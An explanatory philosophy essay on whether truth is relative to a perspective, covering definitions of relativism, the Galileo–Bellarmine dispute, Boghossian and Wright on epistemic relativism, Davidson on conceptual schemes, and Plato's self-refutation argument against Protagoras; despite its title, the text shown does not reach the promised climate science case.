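# Is Truth Always Relative to a Perspective? Relativism, Kinds of Truth, and the Case of Climate Science

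## What does it mean to say that truth depends on perspective?

Relativism about truth is the view that the same claim can be true from one perspective and false from another, and that there is no neutral position from which to settle which perspective is right. The perspective may belong to a person, a culture, a historical period, a language or a scientific theory. Philosophers have argued over the idea since the fifth century BC, when the Greek thinker Protagoras said that man is the measure of all things. John Grote was probably the first to use the English word "relativism", in 1865, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Relativism*.

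Outside philosophy, people say "it depends on your perspective" about taste, morals, religion and politics, and sometimes about science, including climate science. The phrase can mean several things, most of which are compatible with there being one truth for everybody. Telling them apart requires a few terms.

### Sentences, propositions and truth

A sentence is a string of words. A proposition is what someone says by using a sentence on a particular occasion, and what people believe, doubt or deny. When two people each say "I'm happy", they use one sentence to state two propositions, one about each speaker, and one may be true while the other is false. An English speaker who says "snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiß" use two sentences to state one proposition.

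A proposition's truth value is whether it is true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether truth belongs primarily to propositions, sentences, beliefs or utterances, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Truth* (2006), all of these are meaningful and can be used to make claims about the world. Propositions are convenient for discussing relativism because the question is whether two people who judge the same proposition differently can both be right.

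Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the equivalence schema: it is true that *p* if and only if *p*, where "p" can be any declarative sentence. For example, it is true that Brutus killed Caesar if and only if Brutus killed Caesar. The logician Alfred Tarski made a version of the schema for sentences into a test that any adequate theory of truth has to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) observes that rival theorists accept the schema but disagree about whether it is all there is to say about truth. No believer, culture or body of evidence appears in the schema. To find out whether it is true that Brutus killed Caesar, one asks about Brutus and Caesar, not about who believes it. A relativist about truth therefore has to explain what role perspective plays.

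The schema also helps to distinguish truth from belief, justification and certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives simple examples. If a tossed coin lands heads and nobody ever looks at it, it is true that it landed heads, although nobody believes so and nobody can find out. William is convinced, for no particular reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does, so his belief is true but unjustified. Late in a match, the home team is so far behind that the spectators are certain, with good reason, that it will lose, but it wins in the final seconds, so their belief was false.

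Philosophers have long disagreed about what more there is to say about truth, taking four main positions. Correspondence theorists, including G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell from about 1910, hold that a belief is true when it corresponds to a fact. For example, the belief that Ramey sings is true because the world contains the fact of Ramey's singing. These theorists have had trouble explaining exactly what "corresponds" means.

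Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Truth is then a relation among beliefs, with no separate world for them to match. The theory appealed mostly to idealists, who saw little or no gap between the mind and what it thinks about.

The American pragmatists tied truth to inquiry and practice. Charles Sanders Peirce thought true beliefs are the ones that would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry. William James thought they are the ones that are satisfactory to believe, because later experience will not upset them.

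Deflationists hold that the equivalence schema exhausts the matter. Political history explains why it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and physics explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun, so there is no shared nature of truth for a theory to uncover. The word "true" is useful all the same, because it lets people endorse and generalise, as in "everything Smith says is true", without repeating each thing Smith says. (Pluralists about truth think that different accounts are right for different subjects.)

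None of the four is a form of relativism as it stands. Correspondence theorists usually assume a single world that exists independently of how anyone describes it, so truth can hardly vary with the judge. The coherence theory comes closest to relativism, because two incompatible systems of belief might both be coherent, and a proposition could then be true in one and false in the other. The British idealist Harold Joachim avoided this by insisting that there is only one "whole complete truth", which any actual judgment captures in part. Peirce's account similarly depends on inquirers eventually agreeing. If separate communities could settle permanently on opposite answers, we would need some other way to decide which answer counted as true.

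### Four things the phrase can mean

When people say "it depends on your perspective", they often mean only that people believe different things. Galileo believed that the earth goes round the sun and his opponent Cardinal Bellarmine did not, but only one of them was right. In *Is Truth Relative?*, the philosopher Michael Lynch suggests that people who say "it is true for me but not for you" usually mean "I believe it, you don't" and want to change the subject.

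Martin Kusch describes two scholarly versions of this reading in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on relativism. Descriptive relativists claim that different cultures have fundamentally different standards, for instance in morals. Methodological relativists add that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. An anthropologist could accept both and still think that one of the cultures was right in an absolute sense.

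In other cases the speaker has left something unsaid. "It is 25 degrees" describes a warm day in Celsius and a freezing one in Fahrenheit. "The barn is nearby" is true or false only given the speaker's location. Wright (2008), in *Relativism about Truth Itself*, points out that it is four o'clock only relative to a time zone. Paul Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, uses the example "It is raining", which on the standard view is short for a claim about rain at some place and time.

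Once a speaker specifies the missing detail, such as the place or the temperature scale, the claim is true or false for everyone. A person in dry Chicago can agree that it is raining in New York. A Canadian who says it is 25 degrees and an American who says it is 77 seem to disagree until each names the scale.

Contextualists think that many more sentences work like this than one would guess, including sentences about what is fun or right. Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language who has written a book against relativism, explains the consequence in *An Interview with Herman Cappelen*, published by Filosofisk supplement. If "this is fun" means that it is fun by Cappelen's standards, then it can be true for everyone, including people who are bored. Different speakers can use the same words to state different propositions, but the truth of each proposition does not vary from person to person.

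On a subtler view, some truths are available only to people with certain concepts. Someone who has never heard of chess can see the pieces on a board but can't think that the king is in checkmate, even if it is true. Chess can be learned in an afternoon, but the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1985 that some concepts, particularly ethical ones, belong to a whole form of life, so only people who take part in it can state the truths that need those concepts. He contrasted such truths with an "absolute conception of the world", a description that any investigators could arrive at, however different from us they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes truths of the restricted sort as "real but visible only from a certain angle". Different ways of life may let people see different truths, but those truths don't contradict each other.

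The remaining reading, the radical one, is that the same proposition can be true for one judge and false for another. MacFarlane (2011), in *Relativism*, illustrates it with a Vegemite sandwich. Joe, who loves Vegemite, says that the sandwich is tasty. Sasha, who hates it, rejects what Joe said. If Joe had meant only "tasty to me", Sasha would have had nothing to reject, since she can grant that Joe likes it. So, on the relativist's account, Joe affirms and Sasha denies the same proposition, that the sandwich is tasty, and its truth depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it. Joe's assertion is accurate as assessed by Joe but not as assessed by Sasha. If Joe later comes to hate Vegemite, Joe will be right to say that the earlier opinion was wrong.

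It matters whose tastes determine whether an assertion is accurate. If the *speaker's* tastes settle this once and for all, then Joe's remark is simply correct, and Sasha has to admit it. MacFarlane reserves the name "truth relativism" for theories on which the *assessor's* tastes decide, so that an assertion is accurate or inaccurate only relative to an assessor.

Philosophers call this last reading strong relativism, the view that the same belief can be true in one framework and false in another. Williams's view is a weak relativism, on which a belief may be true in one framework and fail to be true in another only because people there cannot express it. Differences of belief and unfinished sentences are not examples of either kind of relativism about truth.

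The strong view also faces a difficulty that the others avoid. The philosopher Harvey Siegel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that "true for S" has to mean something more than "S believes it" and something less than "true", and he doubts that relativists can find anything in between. MacFarlane's sandwich example is one attempt to find it. Joe can be wrong about whether the sandwich is tasty even by his own standards, for instance if he hasn't tried it yet, so whether the assertion is true as Joe assesses it depends on more than whether he believes it.

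### Defining relativism

Kusch concedes that no definition of relativism has found general approval. Three are in common use.

According to the co-variance definition, relativism is the claim that one thing depends on, and varies with, another, such as moral values with cultures or truth with languages. Relativisms have the form "x is relative to y" and are named for what x and y stand for. Co-variance seems to be necessary for relativism, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemology and Relativism* notes that philosophers disagree about what would be sufficient. Co-variance alone is certainly not sufficient, since a thermometer reading varies with the scale, and this does not make physicists relativists. Philosophers are normally interested in cases where the thing that varies is tied to people, their beliefs, cultures or languages, and where the variation might explain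 a deep disagreement.

One can instead define relativism by what relativists deny. They chiefly deny absolutism, the view that at least some truths or values in the area under discussion hold for all times, places and cultures. Many also deny that a disputed question has at most one correct answer. This definition is broad enough to include Williams, as well as writers such as the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who refused the label. Its weakness is that it leaves open what relativists think truth does depend on.

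The hidden-parameter definition fills that gap. In *What is Relativism?*, Boghossian says that a relativist claims to have discovered that truths of some kind "involve an unexpected relation to a parameter". Boghossian's model is Galileo on motion. People had supposed that things simply move or stay still, but they do so only relative to a frame of reference. Similarly, the moral relativist claims that "It is wrong to sell people as slaves" is really about wrongness according to some moral code, and is true relative to the United Nations' code and false relative to that of ancient Greece. Boghossian adds that no value of the parameter may be privileged. Someone who said that the centre of the earth is the one correct frame for all motion would have a relational theory of motion without being a relativist about it.

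This definition fails to distinguish sentences whose truth is relative from sentences that are merely incomplete.

If the parameter is part of what speakers say, then, as Boghossian objects, "slavery is wrong according to code M" is only a remark about what follows from M. People with opposite morals could both accept it, so their moral disagreement disappears. If the parameter instead bears on whether what they say is true, the two sides do dispute one proposition, as in the case of Joe and Sasha. Cappelen notes that the vocabulary is awkward as a result, because much of what older writers called relativism is contextualism, now the main rival of relativism in the newer sense.

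The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cognitive Relativism* reduces relativism about truth to two claims: the truth value of any statement is relative to some standpoint, and no standpoint is metaphysically privileged over all the others. The second claim is the more controversial one, since a believer in objective truth could accept the first and add that the standpoint that counts is God's. Critics tend to take the second claim to mean that every standpoint is as good as any other, which hardly any relativist believes; Rorty called that idea "silly". Relativists allow that one standpoint may be more consistent than another, or yield better predictions, but they deny that such merits show it to be the one correct standpoint. Much of the debate is about whether their other commitments nonetheless imply that all standpoints are equally valid.

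Epistemic relativism is a separate thesis about what justifies a belief. An epistemic relativist would say that there is no absolute fact about whether the evidence available to Galileo and Bellarmine supported Galileo's view, because the two men had different standards for what counts as evidence. One can accept this and still think it is absolutely true that the earth goes round the sun.

Global relativists hold that all truth is relative to a framework, while local relativists confine the claim to an area such as taste or morals, and often exempt science. Global relativism has to apply to itself, which exposes it to the charge of self-refutation. Relativism about taste escapes that charge because it is not itself a matter of taste. Local relativism is now much more common among philosophers. Its defenders usually argue from features peculiar to their chosen area, so a successful argument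 about the taste of Vegemite does not by itself show that truths about ocean temperature are relative.

### Scepticism and fallibilism

Relativists and sceptics often start from the same observation. People have different beliefs about what is true, Lynch writes, and nobody can step outside their own beliefs to check whose are objectively true. Sceptics conclude that there is an objective truth but we cannot find out what it is, while relativists conclude that there is none to find. The two views can still be close, as when the ancient writer Sextus Empiricus argued that everything is relative and inferred the sceptic's conclusion that we should suspend judgment about the nature of things.

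Fallibilism is the milder view that any of our beliefs might turn out to be mistaken. Lynch argues that it goes naturally with objective truth, though people sometimes take it for a step towards relativism. If truth were whatever each person believes, nobody would ever be wrong. Relativists who tie truth to a culture's standards, or to what someone would believe after careful reasoning, can allow for mistakes, but only by those standards.

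A coin that has landed but not been checked shows how scepticism, fallibilism and relativism differ. A sceptic says that nobody can know how it landed. A fallibilist says "heads, I think, but I may be wrong". A relativist about coins would have to say that it landed heads for one person and tails for another. A surveyor who reports a distance give or take a metre is a fallibilist, and the margin of error makes sense only if there is an actual distance to get wrong.

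## Why have people thought that all truth is relative?

People usually become relativists because they notice that human beliefs vary, that evidence doesn't settle some disagreements, that their own standards of evidence are hard to defend, and that one situation can be described in many ways, or because they want to be tolerant. Most of these starting points are sound, but an argument that begins from one of them may show only that beliefs, concepts or justifications vary, not that truth does.

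### Differences between cultures

Reports of distant peoples have long made relativism attractive. The French essayist Michel de Montaigne, who drew on accounts of cannibals, wrote in 1580 that people have no test of truth beyond the opinions and customs of their own country. The standard modern example is the Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in 1937. When a granary collapses on people sitting in its shade, the Azande know that termites had eaten the supports, but they also say that witchcraft explains why it fell while those people were underneath. To find out who is responsible, they give poison to a chicken, ask a question, and take the answer from whether the bird lives or dies.

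A relativist can argue from this case as follows:

1. The Azande believe that witchcraft causes misfortune, and Western scientists believe that it does not.
2. Neither culture is in error.
3. So the proposition that witchcraft causes misfortune is true for the Azande and false for Western scientists.

The difference in belief is real here, though scholars have sometimes exaggerated such differences. The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language gives its speakers a conception of time very different from that of Europeans. But in 1983 Ekkehart Malotki showed that Hopi has tenses, units of time such as days and months, and words for yesterday and tomorrow.

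The argument depends on the claim that neither culture is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people are reluctant to attribute widespread and systematic error to another culture or to their own, and relativism spares them from explaining who is mistaken. But this reluctance is not evidence that neither culture is wrong. An Azande farmer and a Western engineer can agree that termites caused the collapse but disagree about whether anything else made it happen while people were sitting there. The farmer's belief in a witch does not mean there was one. Talk of what is "true for the Azande" also assumes that a culture has a single settled view, but the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that cultures are porous, inconsistent and open to change.

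The argument is more plausible for matters that people settle by convention. In Plato's account, Protagoras held that whatever a city establishes as just or lawful is so for that city. If a city's law gives the family house to the eldest child, the eldest child owns the house there. But foreigners with other laws can agree that the child owns it, so this is not a relative truth.

### Disputes that nothing settles

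Relativists have a stronger case when nobody in a dispute seems to be ignorant of anything. Suppose that honest, intelligent and well-informed people argue for generations, no new information moves them, and neither side makes any obvious mistake. Some relativists infer that both sides are right, each from its own perspective. (Philosophers call such a dispute a faultless disagreement.)

The inference fails when evidence is merely missing. Nobody will ever learn whether Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs when he died, but two historians who guessed differently would not both be right. Relativists need disputes in which no evidence is missing, and the best candidates concern values. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, disagree with followers of Kant about whether one may push a man off a footbridge to his death to save five other people from a runaway trolley. Jussi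 Suikkanen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, finds the same difficulty in this case that Boghossian raised about slavery. Both sides already agree that pushing the man is right by utilitarian standards and wrong by Kantian ones, so relativism about rightness removes the disagreement it was supposed to explain.

The philosopher Carol Rovane responds by basing relativism on beliefs that do not contradict each other but that nobody can hold together, rather than on disagreement. An Indian traditionalist believes that deference to parents is a duty, and an American individualist believes it is not. Rovane thinks that each has a truth that belongs to one way of life, and that no one can fully live both. This may be a good description of moral life, but Rovane has given up the claim that the same proposition is true for one side and false for the other.

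### Galileo, Bellarmine and neutral ground

Some disputes last because the parties disagree about what counts as evidence. Galileo announced his first telescopic discoveries in 1610 and later used such discoveries to argue for Copernicus's proposal that the earth goes round the sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, held that the sun goes round the earth because of biblical passages. Richard Rorty argued in 1979 that each man worked within a "grid" that determined what could be evidence about the planets, and that neither could appeal to a neutral standard.

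The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting argument, which Harvey Siegel calls "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism", in roughly these steps:

1. Galileo and Bellarmine can settle their dispute in a non-relative way only if they have a neutral standard for choosing between their standards of evidence.
2. They have no such standard.
3. So they cannot settle it in a non-relative way.
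4. So epistemic relativism is true.

The last step does not follow. Steven Hales tries to fill the gap by eliminating the alternatives. If an analytic philosopher and a Catholic who relies on the Catechism disagree about the soul, they can argue until one gives in, compromise, look for an ambiguity, become sceptics or become relativists. Hales thinks relativism is the most satisfactory choice. J. Adam Carter objects that a belief may end a quarrel and still be false. Hales dismisses scepticism as "throwing in the towel", but the lack of a neutral standard fits scepticism just as well, since one of the two may have been right even though nobody at the time could show which.

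A problem about circularity supports the premise that Bellarmine and Galileo had no neutral standard. Bellarmine could defend the authority of the Bible only by citing the Bible, but Galileo could hardly show that observation is reliable without making observations, or defend induction (the inference from past cases to new ones) without using it. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, explains why this tempts people towards relativism. They may be unwilling to assume that their own framework is correct merely because it is theirs, and also unwilling to admit that they cannot know whether it is. So they may prefer to say that there is no fact about which framework is correct.

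Paul Boghossian replies to this in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), a short book against relativism. He thinks people may rely on the standards they already have, without first proving them correct, until they meet a rival system that is coherent, fundamentally different and successful enough to raise real doubt. He argues that Bellarmine had no such system, because Bellarmine read the Bible with his eyes, trusted that the text would be the same the next day, and deduced its implications. On this account, Bellarmine shared Galileo's basic principles and combined them with a surprising theory about who wrote one book. MacFarlane is not persuaded, arguing that everyone already has to balance principles that sometimes conflict, as when people trust their eyes over what past experience led them to expect, and that someone who also trusts revelation has one more principle to weigh.

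The history is more complicated than Rorty's or Boghossian's version. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, point out that Bellarmine did look through the telescope, contrary to a well-known story that Boghossian repeats, and that he asked the Jesuit astronomers in Rome for their opinion. Galileo and Bellarmine both accepted that everything in the Bible is true when read correctly, and that observation is a proper source of evidence. Galileo argued that the Church should not commit itself to a reading of Scripture on questions that observation and reasoning might one day settle. Bellarmine argued that it should keep to the reading on which the early Church Fathers agreed. Each could accept the other's principle in general, but they disagreed about which one applied to the motion of the earth.

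The telescope did not decide the matter either. Venus shows a full cycle of phases, like the moon, which indicated that it circles the sun. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a system in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, and this system predicted the same phases. Galileo trusted that further discoveries would favour Copernicus. Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the two ways of proceeding were equally rational, and that there is no absolute fact about which was more rational.

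Even if they are right, their conclusion is about justification, and Bellarmine himself did not treat the truth about the earth as relative. In *Letter on Galileo's Theories*, his April 1615 reply to one of Galileo's supporters, he granted that a true demonstration of the earth's motion would change how the Church should treat the relevant biblical passages, and that it would be better to admit to not understanding them than to call a demonstrated truth false. He added that nobody had shown him such a demonstration and that he doubted one existed.

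### Is epistemic relativism coherent?

Boghossian also argues that nobody can state epistemic relativism coherently. Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, takes the relativist to make three claims:

- There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies.
- Anyone who hopes to speak truly must therefore mean by "this evidence justifies that belief" only that it does so according to the epistemic system that the speaker accepts.
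- There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and none is more correct than the others.

An epistemic system is most naturally understood as a set of general principles, such as the principle that seeing something in good light justifies believing it. The statement "Galileo's observations justify Copernicanism" is true relative to a system if the system's principles, together with the other relevant facts, entail it. Accepting a system means believing its principles. But these principles are unqualified claims about what justifies what, and relativists hold that no such claim is simply true. So relativists who accept a system would have to believe principles that they think are not true.

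Boghossian considers two replies that relativists could make. They could say that the principles are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", but nobody can believe a fragment, so it is hard to see how anyone could accept such principles. Or they could treat the principles as instructions, such as "if you see it, believe it!" But an instruction requires something of people, whereas evidence often only permits a belief. It is also unclear what would make an instruction a matter of evidence rather than morality or prudence. Gideon Rosen, defending the relativist, suggests that people hold an instruction as an epistemic one when they accept it because following it leads to true beliefs, and would drop it if they found that it did not. Boghossian answers that an instruction which leads to false beliefs is then incorrect, so some systems are more correct than others.

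Wright (2008), in *Fear of relativism?*, objects that relativists do not need to reinterpret ordinary claims about evidence as claims about what a standard requires. People who reject a standard can still judge what it requires, so this is different from judging by the standard. The reinterpreted claim is also true or false absolutely, so Boghossian has left out the relative truth that relativists were proposing. Wright thinks they should say that "Galileo's observations justify Copernicanism" is complete as it stands, and is true relative to one set of standards and false relative to another.

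Wright still thinks that the repaired view achieves nothing. The principles that make up a standard must be true or false, and relativists have to say relative to what. If the principles were true absolutely, their consequences would be too. If their truth depended on further standards, the same question would arise about those, without end. If each principle were true relative to itself, every principle would be true. Wright lets relativists reply that only standards someone actually accepts count, and then considers a person deciding whether to adopt a new one. Relativists hold that this person may be free to go either way. But adopting a standard means taking it to be true, and the new standard is not true relative to those the person already has. Some other notion of truth must therefore be involved, and it would work equally well for everyday claims about evidence, which makes relative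 truth "an idle wheel".

Boghossian (2008), in *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa*, agrees with this but defends the original formulation. He says that relativism is a claim about what facts there are, not about what words mean, just as Einstein did not discover that simultaneity is relative by studying how people talk. He also argues that Wright's version fails to preserve disagreement. Someone in New York who says that it is not raining does not disagree with someone in Chicago who says that it is, even if a theory of meaning counts one remark as the denial of the other.

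Boghossian and Wright therefore agree that the deeper problem is explaining what it means to accept a standard if no standard is correct. More modest forms of relativism avoid this problem. MacFarlane gives the example of Bayesians, who measure belief in degrees of probability and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Bellarmine began with great confidence in a literal reading of the Bible, so under that rule he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did to give up the belief that the earth is stationary. Given his starting point, he was no less justified than Galileo. On this view, much justification is relative to a person's starting beliefs, but the rule for revising beliefs is the same for everyone. Boghossian's charge of incoherence applies only to people who deny that there are any absolute truths about justification.

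The meaning of "relativism" continues to shift. *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* (Leiter, 2026) describes how many of Boghossian's arguments reappear in a recent report on the state of the humanities that he co-wrote. In an interview about the report, Boghossian explained that "relativism" in it means the narrow view that epistemic values always depend on moral or practical ones.

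### Three objects or seven

Other relativists start from the idea, held by many philosophers since Kant, that the mind helps to shape the reality it experiences. These conceptual relativists add that people with different languages or cultures may shape it differently. What exists would then depend on a conceptual scheme, a system of categories for dividing things up.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam illustrated the idea by asking how many objects there are on a table. Suppose the table holds three things, A, B and C. On the common-sense view, there are three objects. Mereologists, who study how parts relate to wholes, may also count every combination of these things as an object, which gives seven: A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C and A+B+C. Putnam argued that what is on the table does not determine how anyone must use the word "object", and that both answers are correct, each in its own conceptual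 scheme. He concluded that it makes no sense to speak of objects that exist independently of all such schemes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the difficulty as making this coherent without making it trivial. If the two people mean different things by "object", they don't contradict each other, just as a Celsius reading doesn't contradict a Fahrenheit reading of the same temperature. The mereologist can say that exactly three of the seven objects are not sums, and the other person can say that there are seven ways to pick one or more of the three things. If they mean the same thing, "exactly three" and "exactly seven" contradict each other, and both can be true only if truth is already relative to a scheme, which Putnam's table gives no independent reason to believe. The example does show that "How many objects are there?" has no definite answer until we decide what to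 count.

Some writers have gone further and claimed that schemes can be incommensurable, meaning so different that nobody can translate one into another. Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds". Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we cannot make sense of incommensurable schemes. He assumes that people have different schemes only if their languages resist translation, and asks what it would be like for translation to fail completely.

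We would need some reason to call the untranslatable noises a language. One suggestion is that a language organises the world, or our experience. Davidson replies that we can organise only what contains several things, as we organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. A language can therefore organise the world only if the world contains many things, and a language that sorted the things we recognise would be very like our own. The other suggestion is that a language, or the theory it expresses, fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, so an alien scheme would be one that was largely true yet untranslatable. Davidson thinks we cannot make sense of this, because we do not understand truth in another language apart from translation. Tarski's test for a theory of truth requires the theory to state the conditions under which each foreign sentence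 is true, and the theory does this by translating the sentence.

Davidson then asks whether part of a language might resist translation. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently, and the second is more likely if the friend has good eyes and a clear view. We can choose between these explanations only by assuming that we and the friend agree about much else. To understand strangers at all, we have to assume they are right about most things, and no evidence can then force us to say that the remaining differences are in their concepts and not in their beliefs. So we could never have good reason to judge that their concepts were radically different from ours. Davidson adds that if we can't make sense of people having different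 schemes, we can't say that they all share one either.

The weakest step in this argument is probably the one from understanding to translation. Children learn a first language with nothing to translate it into, and an adult might learn a foreign language in the same way and find parts of it impossible to put into English. But a language that could not be fully translated would support only the weak relativism of Bernard Williams, on which some truths can be stated in one language but not in another.

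### Nietzsche on perspective

Davidson observes that different points of view make sense only if there is a common system on which to plot them. Friedrich Nietzsche did more than any other philosopher to popularise the metaphor of perspective. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he wrote that there is "only a perspective seeing, only a perspective knowing". Many readers have taken this as a statement of relativism, meaning that no account of reality is privileged. They can also cite his description of physics as an interpretation of the world, not an explanation of it. In a notebook entry he never published, he reasoned that there are many kinds of eyes, so there are many kinds of truths, and therefore there is no truth.

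Other scholars, including Maudemarie Clark in a 1990 book, hold that the remark in the *Genealogy* is about knowledge. On this reading, everyone inquires with some interests and assumptions, just as everyone who looks at a building stands somewhere, but that does not mean the building has no shape of its own. The rest of the passage supports this reading, since Nietzsche adds that the more eyes we bring to bear on a thing, the more complete our concept of it will be, and the greater our "objectivity". More eyes could hardly make a concept more complete if each had a separate truth. The notebook entry favours the relativist reading, but it carries less weight than a book Nietzsche chose to publish.

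### Tolerance

People outside philosophy often give a moral reason for relativism. They argue that all cultures deserve respect on their own terms and that it is arrogant to call one outlook objectively superior, so we should regard each outlook as true for those who hold it. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend thought a free society would give all traditions equal rights.

Even if relativism made people more tolerant, this would not be evidence that relativism is true, since a false belief can have good effects. Some defenders accept this point and recommend relativism as an attitude. The sociologist David Bloor, for example, connects it with curiosity and resistance to dogma. Maria Baghramian replies that the same attitude may also encourage carelessness about evidence and a lack of conviction.

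People can be tolerant without being relativists. The French writer Denis Diderot believed in a common human nature and opposed the European mission to civilise the Tahitians. Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols describe a Christian child who learns that other children grow up as Hindus and starts to wonder whether there is any reason to think Christian beliefs are more likely to be right. The child has a good reason to be modest and patient with others, but need not suppose that both religions are true.

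Relativism also does not commit anyone to tolerance. If all values are relative, tolerance is valuable only to people who already value it, and a culture that persecutes its minorities is doing right by its own standards. In a passage of *Fear of Knowledge* that MacFarlane quotes with approval, Boghossian argues that many scholars adopted relativism because they did not want powerful societies to judge weaker ones. He adds that if knowledge belongs so completely to particular perspectives that the powerful cannot criticise the oppressed, then the oppressed cannot criticise the powerful either.

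## Does relativism about truth refute itself?

Global relativism has to apply to itself, and critics since Plato have argued that this refutes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre found it suspicious that critics had refuted relativism so often, since a doctrine that is really refutable needs only one refutation.

### Protagoras and the cold wind

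Protagoras reportedly opened his book *Truth*, which has not survived, with the sentence that man is the measure of all things. We know the doctrine mostly from Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, where Socrates gives the example of a wind that blows on two people and makes only one of them feel cold. Protagoras holds that the wind is cold for the person who feels cold and not cold for the other, and he denies that it is either cold or not cold in itself. More generally, things are for each person as they appear to that person.

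Whether Protagoras's relativism refutes itself depends on what "for" means in "true for me", and *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras* (MacFarlane, 2024) distinguishes several possibilities. Later Greek writers took Protagoras to mean that every appearance is simply true. That doctrine refutes itself because it appears to many people that some appearances are false, so if every appearance is true, some are false. On the reading MacFarlane prefers, coldness is a relation between the wind and a perceiver, and "true for me" only generalises over "cold for me", "sweet for me" and so on. Everyone can then agree that the wind is cold for one person and not for another, and truth does not vary between them.

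The historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat, in *Protagoras and the self-refutation in Plato's Theaetetus* (1976), read Protagoras's doctrine as relativism about truth. On this reading, "the wind is cold" is true for one person and false for another. This is the version that matters for the modern debate.

### Plato's argument

At 171a–c, Socrates turns the doctrine on itself, in roughly these steps:

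1. Whatever a person believes is true for that person. (This is the measure doctrine.)
2. Most people believe that the measure doctrine is false.
3. So it is true for them that the measure doctrine is false.
4. So their belief is true.
5. So Protagoras, who has to accept that their belief is true, must agree that the measure doctrine is false.
6. His opponents do not admit to any mistake, so everyone now rejects the doctrine, including Protagoras, and it is true for nobody.

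The problem is in step 4. In step 3, the doctrine is false *for the opponents*, but step 4 drops "for the opponents". If we keep those words, Protagoras has to grant only that the doctrine is true for him and false for them, which is no more contradictory than the wind being cold for one person and not for another. The argument works only if we can infer "true" from "true for" someone, and Protagoras does not accept that anything is true without qualification.

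Scholars disagree about whether Plato made this mistake. *Reading the περιτροπή* (2006), whose title uses the Greek name for this kind of argument, meaning a "turning around", quotes one critic's complaint that Plato "carelessly" left out the qualifications. Erginel (2009) notes that Burnyeat does not think Plato meant the argument without them. On Burnyeat's interpretation, Protagoras claims that each of us lives in a private world where things are as we believe them to be. His opponents believe that they do not live in such worlds. If things are for them as they believe, then they don't live in such worlds, so Protagoras's claim about everyone is false.

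This argument is better, but it seems to drop a qualification too, though less obviously. Protagoras can say that it is true for his opponents that they do not live in such worlds, and true for him that they do. But this answer weakens the measure doctrine, which was supposed to describe how things stand for everybody and now describes only how things stand for everybody as Protagoras sees it.

Protagoras can still try to turn other people into thinkers for whom his doctrine is true. When Socrates objects that he would be no wiser than a baboon, Plato also lets Protagoras answer that wise people replace worse states with better ones, not false beliefs with true ones. A doctor does this when food that tasted bitter to a sick patient comes to taste sweet. Socrates also imagines Protagoras sticking his head out of the ground to tell Socrates and Theodorus that they are talking nonsense, and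 then running away.

Plato has another objection that does not depend on self-reference. Suppose a doctor says a patient will have a fever tomorrow and the patient disagrees. If the patient wakes up feverish, the patient's belief was false by the patient's own later judgment. People can therefore be wrong even about what will be true for them, so a relativist needs an account of "true for me" that allows for such mistakes.

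### What "true for me" could mean

The simplest account of "true for me" is "believed by me", but this makes the measure doctrine a tautology, that whatever people believe, they believe. Burnyeat made this point, and MacFarlane uses it against Gail Fine, who reads "true for A" in Plato as "true in A's view". Nobody would need to propose or dispute a tautology. Harvey Siegel challenges relativists to find an alternative that is stronger than belief and weaker than truth.

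Jack Meiland tried to dismiss the challenge by arguing that "true-for-Jones" is a single expression, and that asking what "true" means in it is like asking what "cat" means in "cattle". Mitchell, in *Is Global Truth-Relativism Self-Refuting?*, reports Siegel's reply that the comparison fails because "cat" occurs in "cattle" by accident. Relativists, Siegel says, are offering a theory of truth, so they have to explain why their relation deserves to be called truth. Mitchell thinks they can do so by showing that relative truth has the same role in assertion as ordinary truth, an idea he takes from MacFarlane.

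Another proposal is that a belief is true for someone who would hold it after reasoning well, by their own standards, from all the relevant information. This allows for mistakes, since the patient did not have all the information about the fever. It also gives people with shared standards something to argue about. But "information" ordinarily means true information. If that means information that is true for the patient, we have to understand "true for" before we can use the definition.

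Suppose the relativist has an acceptable account of "true for". We can then ask whether it is *true* that the measure doctrine is true for Protagoras. A global relativist cannot say that this is true absolutely, so it must be true for someone, perhaps Protagoras. But then the claim that it is true for Protagoras that the doctrine is true for Protagoras must also be true for someone, and so on without end.

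One way to stop the regress is to treat the first relativized claim as absolutely true or false. MacFarlane attributes to Burnyeat the principle that "the wind is cold" is true for a person if and only if "the wind is cold for that person" is true absolutely. This is a sensible view of winds, but anyone who accepts it accepts that there are absolute truths about how things are for people, and so is no longer a global relativist.

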